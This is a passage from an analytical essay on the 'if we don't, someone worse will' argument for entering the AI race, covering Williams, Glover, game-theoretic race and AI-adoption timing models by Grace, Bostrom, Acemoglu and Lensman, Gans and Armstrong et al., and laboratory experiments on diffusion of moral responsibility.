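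AI policy has some of both. Anyone can join the public debate, but a legislature passes one text and an agency has one head. The fourth premise is also easier to satisfy in policy than in industry, because a group that comments on a bill does not make AI advance faster. The group may do harm of the kind Leicht described, by training its opponents or losing credibility, but probably less than another company building frontier models would do. The vacuum argument therefore supports early influence on AI policy better than it supports racing.

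### Williams's chemist

Bernard Williams gives a well-known example of this argument in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older chemist replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses. The job will go instead to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research with greater zeal.

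Williams therefore grants the first two premises in setting up the story. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, seems to imply that George obviously should take the job. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that answer could be right at all. He paired George with Jim, a traveller whom an army captain invites to shoot one captive so that nineteen others go free. Even someone who thought Jim should shoot might doubt that this was obvious.

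Williams complained that utilitarianism has no room for the idea that a person is "specially responsible for what he does" in a way that he isn't for what others do. *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out the doctrine he was attacking, that I am responsible for any outcome I could have prevented and knowingly didn't. Williams called this negative responsibility. He allowed that Jim would have some responsibility for the deaths if he refused, but held that the soldier who shot, not Jim, would have made them happen. Williams thought that a person who drops his own convictions whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome becomes a mere channel for those plans and loses his integrity.

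Williams also rejected two easy utilitarian arguments for George to refuse the job. George might feel terrible in it, but a utilitarian who believes that taking it is right has to regard the feeling as irrational and give it little weight. His refusal might set an example, but hardly anyone would hear of it. The second reply doesn't apply to a leading AI company, because its refusal to build something would be reported in the news.

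Pomona College (2021), in notes for an ethics course, reads Williams as objecting to how utilitarians think about such choices, more than to the answers they reach. If so, he questions whether adding up consequences should settle the matter at all. His objection applies most strongly to an individual engineer deciding where to work. It is harder to apply to a company, which has no convictions apart from those of the people in it, or to a minister whose job is to look after the interests of others.

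### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (translated into Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) defends judging such choices by their consequences. But he thinks people who say "someone else will" usually count the consequences badly. He begins by noting that the excuse would cover even a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to do the job.

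Glover first deals with people who think their part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm that a hundred such acts do together.

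Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but thinks one person's work hardly changes the odds. If a thousand engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, each one's share is a hundredth of a point. In a population of eight billion, that share amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

Divisibility does not help with George, because the keener man would replace him entirely. Glover thinks that asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help either. A full description of George's act includes the fact that somebody else would take the job if he refused, and with that fact included, the question has the same answer as the question about George alone.

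Glover relied instead on side effects. George could look for more useful research, whereas the other candidate probably does not choose jobs for their usefulness. Joining would make weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who trust George, while refusing on principle would make it a little less so and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he joined intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employer every day. Glover doubted that people can confine that kind of lying to one part of their lives, and expected some self-disgust to follow. In the arithmetic above, the lost research and the added respectability count against joining, and the lying makes the careful actor less likely to stay careful.

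Someone can take a harmful role and do less harm in it than a replacement would, at least for a few years. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis below capacity and used them to protect Jewish workers. His example is harder to apply to a company with investors, because he wanted his factories to fail and such a company can't want that for long.

Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When a small party wins more votes, it seems more worth voting for, so more people vote for it next time. Refusals could spread in the same way, each making the next one easier. But nobody can say in advance how many refusals it takes to start a spiral, so a person deciding whether to refuse can't know if theirs will make a difference.

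Glover conceded that side effects will sometimes be too weak to justify refusing. He thought the argument should be accepted when, for example, an obscure scientist has a large family and no other prospects, and the job would certainly go to someone else. He rejected the alternative, which he called the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist's resolve that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people. He thought we admire the character of people who refuse, and then mistakenly conclude that the refusal must have been right. *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* (Tiefensee, 2019) takes up the same dispute over collective problems such as climate change and, as the title indicates, denies that it matters morally whether one person's act makes a difference.

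Glover concluded that even when the argument is sound, it is sometimes better not to publicise it, and he said he was hiding this conclusion at the end. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. AI companies make their version of the argument in public, and any of their rivals can repeat it.

### Every competitor can call the others worse

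If five companies each say they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. To justify entering, a company only has to be safer than whoever would gain from its absence, but most companies will find that easy to believe too. Suppose two companies would each cause 6 units of harm, and each thinks the other would cause 10. Both therefore enter, causing 12 units of harm plus whatever their competition adds, and neither has kept out anyone worse.

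The unilateralist's curse probably makes this more likely, because the companies that go ahead will tend to be those most confident in their own safety. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of the industry's leaders before it began, make a similar point about its origins. They say that nobody who worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence might be as difficult as a rocket launch went on to found OpenAI, and that the people who did found it were able to convince themselves it would be all right.

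Yudkowsky and Soares come to this argument already believing that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will kill everyone, so they reject the third premise and think it makes no difference which company is more careful. Grace makes the point more cautiously, arguing that it does no good for the safety-minded team to win if it can't make its system safe enough.

For anyone less pessimistic, the defenders' best answer is that outsiders can check some of these claims. They can compare companies' test results, accident records and share of staff working on safety, and see which companies let inspectors publish findings the companies would rather keep private. A company that does well on all of these measures has better evidence for its claims than its own opinion. But the comparisons are better evidence of how a company behaves now than of what it would do if a rival were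 a month ahead.

### How belief in a race can start one

Grace (2022) used three small games to show that a dangerous technology need not produce a race. In the first, an ordinary arms race, each of two players can spend 1 unit on weapons, and a player with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. Building is better whatever the other player does. In the second, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose 10, so a player has no reason to build even if the other does. The third is a mixture. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. One player's average result is then:

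| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

In this game each player's best move is to copy the rival, so the choice depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, building is the better choice once a player thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build, so even a modest suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wants.

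Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and the result depends heavily on the one for extinction. Extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If it counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, and everything else stays the same, a player should hold back until the chance that the rival will build exceeds 92%. People who think AI might kill everyone therefore have more reason than most to wait while a rival's intentions are unclear.

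If the rival is certain to build, it is better in Grace's game to build too, unless the chance of disaster is above 90%, because the rival's project brings the same danger anyway. This is the strongest form of the vacuum argument, but it assumes that the second project adds no danger of its own. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, pointed out in a 2026 essay on slowing AI that it might add some, since two attempts to make AI safe can fail separately. If each has an independent 50% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one does is 75%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, the average loss is then 76 from building alongside the rival and 55 from holding back.

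Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the other does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere between what the two countries want. There is a strong argument for rushing if the other country is rushing, but if it isn't, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. On these figures, going slow is better for anyone who thinks a world led by the rival would be worth more than about a ninth of a world led by their own side. Someone who thinks a rival's victory is no better than extinction would rush whatever the other country did, so the decision depends a good deal on how much worse the other side is.

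He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, but if both keep saying that the other will obviously defect, they can make it true. He accepts that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush whatever anyone else does, and would not want an agreement to slow down. Defenders of racing need only one such player for their argument, and they can usually point to one.

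The fact that builders are moving fast doesn't by itself show that speed is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She objects that people use the story of a race to justify imposing high risks on others and not even trying to get other players to slow down.

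Speed may be a mistake even against a rival who will certainly race. In a spreadsheet model from 2022, Grace set the chance that unsafe AI causes doom at only 7%, with a further 7% chance that it locks in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is a little more likely to misuse a victory. A player who switches entirely to safety gives up a 50% chance of being first, but the rival benefits from half of that player's safety work. Switching is still the player's best choice, because getting the likely winner halfway to safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

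The player in Grace's model influences the rival without racing, which matters for the argument that someone worse will take the place of a company that drops out. Defenders of that argument have two good replies. The rival may ignore the safety research, a point Grace attributes to a friend in the same essay. And some safety research may need access to the most capable models, which a company that has dropped out will not have. If the rival gets much less than half the value of outsiders' work, the model no longer clearly favours safety.

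### Where the argument stops

The vacuum argument compares an actor with its rivals, so it can be used to defend any risk as long as a rival would take a bigger one. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Even the most careful company in the industry can be taking part in something far riskier than bridge engineers would accept.

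The arithmetic does set a limit. Suppose the careful company cuts a corner to keep up, and its harm rises from 6 to 7, and later to 8. Each time, it can say that it would otherwise fall behind a rival whose harm is 10. With an added harm of 1, its argument fails when its own harm reaches 9. But the company has to notice this for itself, when its staff, investors and reputation all depend on carrying on. If the rival meanwhile gets worse and its harm rises to 12, the limit moves to 11.

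A company can respond to this argument by saying in advance when it would stop competing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. On paper, this answers the argument, but the promise would apply only if OpenAI judged the rival to be safety-conscious, and a company that races because it believes its rivals are worse will be slow to reach that judgement.

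Another answer is to race now and stop later. A company that gets far enough ahead could use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. He warns that this time lasts only until competitors catch up, which may not take long if everyone is racing to get a lead they can burn.

Carlsmith also considers dropping out of the race altogether. A developer might do so because the risks are too high, to take a little pressure off the others, or because it hopes everyone in its position would do the same. It might also decide that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable, even if someone else will do it anyway, which is close to Williams's point about George. Carlsmith acknowledges that dropping out doesn't solve the problem, since whoever stays in the race still poses the danger. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint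 can give authoritarian states an advantage. Much of his essay is about restraint that binds every competitor, which would remove the first premise.

How someone responds to such proposals is some evidence of whether they believe the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI researchers now often say China will build powerful AI if they don't, but that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began. They would expect anyone who thought either side building it would be horrible to at least raise the idea of a treaty. George could take the job and still vote to close the laboratory. Glover feared that George would look like a hypocrite if he campaigned against the work while doing it, but George's colleagues would have better reason to doubt him if he voted to keep the laboratory open.

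## Mathematical models of waiting and of racing

Grace's small games show that the choice between building and holding back depends on the payoffs. Larger models address how long to hold back, or how much safety competitors will give up. In one family, a single planner decides when society should start using a risky technology. In the other, several teams compete to build it with nobody in charge.

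None of these models covers waiting in the sense of staying out of AI policy. A planner needs taxes or prohibitions to delay the use of AI, so a model that supports delay is, if anything, an argument for early rules.

### Delay when time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

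Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. Each quiet year is mildly good news, and by Bayes' rule the probability falls like this:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The two economists start μ at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. They set λ at 5% a year, so a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. With these figures, μ falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty.

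A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck (η is the chance of being unable to switch back). The bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which equals the output it would have had from the old technology plus the damage δ, minus what the new technology still produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g turns a growing yearly amount into a present value.

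The least harmful sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow as fear of a disaster fades. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 4% discount rate, 2% growth for the old technology, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, but 78% after 40.

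If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology, and so much of the benefit lies in the distant future that a few years' delay loses little of it. This result holds only if damages are larger than the technology's own output. If they are smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

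Some of the delay in the example comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally good, not from danger. At first there is almost nothing to gain from switching, and under the formula no sector switches for about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. AI that is already much better than what it replaces would justify an earlier start.

Private firms switch too soon in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damages to set it. A single tax rate can slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. Another option is a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using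 the technology until a set date. Some version of this rule is provably better than no rule, at least when firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, but it has to be in place before the dangerous sectors adopt the technology.

### Delay when only use reveals the danger

In that model, people learn about the danger just because time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if harms can be discovered only through use. In that case, slower adoption also slows learning.

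His model has two periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit b per period, but if AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially assigns probability μ to AI being harmful. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, which is slightly below 1.

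Suppose first that society can stop using AI once it finds harm. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of b − μd. It also reveals the truth, so in the second period society keeps the benefit if AI is safe and stops if it isn't, which is worth δ(1 − μ)b. Adoption is worthwhile when the sum is positive:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expected value it gives implies a plus.) With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, a planner without learning should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 33%. Learning through use raises this limit to about 49%. Between those figures, the planner expects a loss in the first period but should adopt anyway, because the information is worth more than the loss. This is close to Klevanoff's 2017 argument that it is better to make reversible mistakes early.

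If society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it, the same numbers with a 30% chance of harm reduce the best first-period adoption from 100% to about 59%, because any sector that adopts AI may be stuck with it. At a 35% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would not adopt AI at all, but one who learns through use should still try it in about 46% of the economy. If the chance of harm is above roughly 38%, it is better not to adopt AI at all.

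The type of harm determines which kind of learning is more realistic. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he points out that a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Laboratory tests work better for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as many drugs. Learning through use is close to useless for a danger that could kill a large part of humanity, because the first clear signal may be the disaster itself.

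His reversible case also depends on a government that acts on what it learns, as the planner in the model does by dropping AI in the next period. Amba Kak's example of social media suggests that the irreversible case is often the better guide. Acemoglu and Lensman accept the general point about learning and list experiments with early adoption in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

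A disaster lowers output in those models and kills everyone in Nick Bostrom's, yet he recommends much shorter delays because he counts the people who die while society waits. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching now beats never launching when

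(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit is so high because the prize is 35 times the stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Most of the acceptable risk therefore depends on the medical assumption that ageing will stop.

"Never" is also a weak alternative to compare with. Bostrom's next version lets safety research lower the risk over time, so that the choice is when to launch. Write p for the current risk, r for the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ for the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ for the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Setting the derivative of expected life-years to zero shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

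p × r > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much the chance of catastrophe falls in a year. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, less the small chance of dying in that year after a launch. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the two sides are equal when p is 18.6%. A world that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years for the risk to fall to that level, while one that starts at 5% should launch at once.

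The later refinements move these dates in both directions. In the table each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
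| Extra years worth less to those with many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Even under the most cautious of these settings, shown in the last row, the risk at launch is high, at about 18% in the first case, 21% in the second and 58% in the third.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice comes from a version of his model with two phases, before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly what people can do. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. After AGI arrives, research removes risk at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, and then slows further. With an initial risk of 50%, the best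 pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If the planner can also bring AGI forward, the best plan is to skip the five years and then take the same pause.

The advice depends on being able to pause. In this scenario, five years of ordinary research followed by the pause would bring a 50% risk down to about 20%. Skipping the five years but keeping the pause leaves it at 26%, a modest increase in exchange for reaching the benefits sooner. Skipping both leaves it at 50%. A developer who hurries to AGI and then finds a competitor a few months behind is in this last position. Bostrom says that any lead the frontrunner has now is "measured in a small number of months".

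He also lets developers test the system and use the results to decide when to launch. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, good test results lead to an earlier launch. Most of the benefit of testing would disappear if the people in charge had already decided to launch.

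Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a second one when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes exempted on national-security grounds. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. His equations include none of these effects. Several of them would favour pausing late and briefly, as he recommends, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is.

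### Objections to Bostrom's model

Critics object most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. He doesn't claim that this is the right view all things considered, and in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be justified if they made humanity's survival more likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) uses the same kind of trade-off with humanity's survival as the goal. The risk of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity, and the yearly chance of that is far smaller than the yearly chance that a given person dies. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% and safety research again removes 10% of the AI risk each year, the threshold for launching falls from 18.6% to just under 1%, and a world that starts with a 50% AI risk should wait about 38 years instead of 9.

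Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish actors who care about their own survival will accept more risk than humanity should, so spreading a technique that makes a launch safer may lead them to launch sooner.

Commenters under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that even people who care mostly about the living want more than years of healthy life, because they also want their children to do well and the world not to end. One pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a remote chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care far more about their families and friends than about distant descendants, which gives the paper's focus on the living more weight than its critics allow. Bostrom answered that he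 was examining one component of a more complicated ethics. That is a fair defence, but it means that the paper's tables should not be used to set a launch date.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treated Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. He added that he was 58 and would like to survive to 65. Bostrom's model suggests that people of different ages should disagree about when to launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while the young have time to wait for a safer one.

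The death rate in the model is also too high for short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive are not close to death. The lower rate is the right one for a decision about the next year or two. Using it cuts the threshold in the 10% example from 18.6% to about 6%. The rate would rise as the present population aged, so the correction matters less for a delay of several decades.

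Finally, ordinary medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could change the answer a good deal. He thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, until the risk was minimal. He varies the rate of safety progress across dozens of cases but doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

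### The race between two teams

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the date, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that nobody can. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and k (μ in the original) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

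A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures its hostility toward rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, and suppose both choose safety s. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

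- Its chance of winning rises by ε/k. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/k.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only when it wins, so the team loses ε/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, so se/k = 1/2 and s = k/(2e). If this value of s is more than 1, both teams choose full safety. With k = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would do better by agreeing on full safety, which would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5.

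For n teams the same reasoning gives s = k/(ne). The formulas are different when teams know their own skill, or everyone's. With k = 1, the chance of disaster comes out as follows:

| Teams | e = 1, nobody's skill known | e = 1, own or everyone's known | e = 0.5, nobody's known | e = 0.5, only own known | e = 0.5, everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 63% | 53% |
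| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make things worse in every column of the table. The table doesn't cover an exception, which occurs when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill level. Only weak teams then take risks, and when there are many teams, a weak one is unlikely to win.

Halving hostility removes the danger for two teams that know nothing about either team's skill, and reduces it in every other case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared technology, joint projects and mergers as ways to reduce hostility or the number of teams.

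Surprisingly, every row of the table shows the least danger when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak gambles because it has little chance of winning safely. A team that knows everyone's position gambles when a rival is close behind. AI companies publish their test scores and watch each other's releases, so they are probably nearer to the columns where teams know a good deal. But the three writers acknowledge that the model leaves out a drawback of secrecy, which is that teams that hide their progress will find it harder to trust each other enough to make an agreement.

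### A careful newcomer in the race

If a third team joins two fully hostile ones and behaves as they do, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If the newcomer instead never gives up any safety, and its rivals know this, the chance stays at almost exactly 50% under the same equations. The newcomer wins only about 4% of the time because it is slow, and the two original teams cut their safety slightly, from 50% to 48%, because they have one more competitor to beat.

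A careful newcomer with average skill therefore does no good in this game by being careful. It helps only if it is much more skilled than its rivals, replaces one of them (the case covered by the arithmetic of replacement), or changes how they behave. The original game doesn't include changes in rivals' behavior, but it is easy to extend to include them.

Let t be the speed that a team loses for each unit of safety, which is 1 in the original model. The safety level that teams settle on is then k/(n × e × t). A third team multiplies n by 1.5, so to avoid increasing the danger it has to lower either hostility (e) or t by a third for every team. It could lower t by inventing safety methods that slow teams down less and giving them away. Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that rivals copy one company's safety practices, would have to achieve roughly this. A newcomer to a race with five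 teams would have to lower t by only a sixth.

Even in the version where everyone's skill is known, a leader can use its lead for safety. If the best team is ahead of the second by a gap D, it can maintain a safety level of up to D/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With k = 1 and full hostility, the average gap between two teams is a third, which is why the table shows a 67% chance of disaster. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to a sixth. Every new entrant, careful or not, tends to reduce the lead that the frontrunner could use for safety.

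Agreements change the result most. If two fully hostile teams both commit to full safety, the danger falls from 50% to zero and neither loses its place in the race. The gain from cheating is fairly small. With k = 1, a team that cheats does best by lowering its safety to about 82%, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, and a modest penalty would remove that gain. If cheating goes unpunished, the other team will lower its safety too, and step by step both return to 50% safety and a payoff of 0.25. The example supports inspections and penalties more than trust, and it assumes that each team can see the other's level of safety.

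### Numbers that nobody has measured

All these results depend on values the modellers chose. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a consultancy's forecast and doubled a survey answer to get their chance of disaster, and they say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. Bostrom assumed a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, but no such system existed when he wrote, and he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the race model, k is the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the danger in the simplest two-team case from 50% to zero. Nobody knows which value better fits frontier AI, or whether a single number can describe it.

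The models are more useful for working out what a person has to believe to hold a given position. Someone who wants to delay AI until its harms are better understood has to believe that testing or time will reveal those harms without wide use. Someone who wants to hurry to AGI and pause there has to believe that the leader will be able to pause.

Researchers could measure some of the quantities in these models. They could count the known harms of AI systems that testers found before release and those that came to light only afterwards, which would help decide between Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption and Gans's. They could also estimate how many weeks a safety requirement adds to a release, and check whether competitors adopt a method after one company publishes it. Hostility and the chance of catastrophe are much harder to observe.

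The models have omissions that better measurements would not fix. Their planners never face an election or a lobbyist, so the models can't show whether an advocate should push for a law this year. The race happens once, between teams that calculate their best move exactly and care only about the outcome. Real developers have employees who object, regulators who ask questions, and several releases a year in which to learn how their rivals behave. Any of these might make developers more or less willing to cut safety than the models predict.

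## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

The race models assume that teams calculate their best move and make it without moral scruples. Economists have run experiments on how real people behave when they can tell themselves that somebody else would do the harm anyway. Separately, researchers in Britain and the United States have spent years watching people play games that simulate an AI race.

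### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had each participant choose alone between receiving €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. Participants had already watched a video of the experimenters gassing mice. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed.

In Falk and Szech's experiment, 57 of the 124 people who decided alone (46%) took money in exchange for a mouse's life. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that in the two-person market, 26 of 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less at least once in ten rounds. Falk and Szech also ran a market with many traders, where the price of a mouse's life fell steeply.

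In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk linked behaviour in markets to the saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." That reasoning can't explain behaviour in the two-person market, where either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal, but it fits the larger market better.

Bartling and colleagues doubted that the market was responsible, because people had decided once when alone but ten times in the market. They ran a similar experiment in Zurich with 666 participants, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Among people who decided once, 41% took 10 francs or less instead of the donation without a market, and 42% did so with one. Over ten rounds, the figures rose to 69% and 75% because of repetition, and the gap between them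 was not statistically significant. Behaviour didn't get steadily worse from round to round, but more than half of those deciding without a market changed their price at least once, and the 69% includes anyone who accepted 10 francs or less in any round. An AI developer also has many chances to make an exception, because it faces a new decision with every release.

### Groups in which one person is enough

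Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people, mostly undergraduates, into groups of eight. Everyone chose at the same moment between €10 and nothing, and if even one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it, compared with 46% of the 124 people who decided alone. (The figures for people deciding alone match those from 2013, so the two papers probably share a control group.)

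The belief that someone else would take the money anyway led more people to take it, but barely changed the outcome. Every group lost all its mice, and each of the sixteen would almost certainly have lost them without that belief. If people in groups had behaved exactly like people on their own, 54% of whom refused the money, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse was 0.54^8, or about 0.7%. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, where people act out of misjudgement rather than for money.

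The excuse was also more accurate than the participants realised. One person's refusal saved the mice only if the other seven refused too. At the rates observed, the chance of that was about 0.2%, but half the participants put it above 10%. Those who thought their own choice was more likely to matter were much less likely to take the money, so correcting their overestimates would probably have made them behave worse. Even so, about 18% of those who were certain that refusing would save nothing refused anyway, as Williams's chemist might have done.

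Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or give it up so that €15 went to the charity. In the groups, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. In some groups, members chose one after another and could see earlier choices. The table gives the share of people who took the money.

| | Alone | Group, all at once | Group, one after another |
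|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46% | 59% | not run |
| Charity, first round | 40% | 58% | 72% |
| Charity, second round | about 40% | 71% | 86% |

People who went first in the last kind of group took the money 43% of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. Once somebody had taken it, almost everyone after them did too. By the second round, when most groups had seen their donation disappear, 77% of those going first took it. The excuse therefore had little effect until people had seen someone do the harmful thing, after which its effect was very strong.

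### Markets in which anyone can take the next sale

Of these experiments, the one in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) most resembles a competitive industry. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every sale cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The profit per sale shrank as trading went on, until a buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share.

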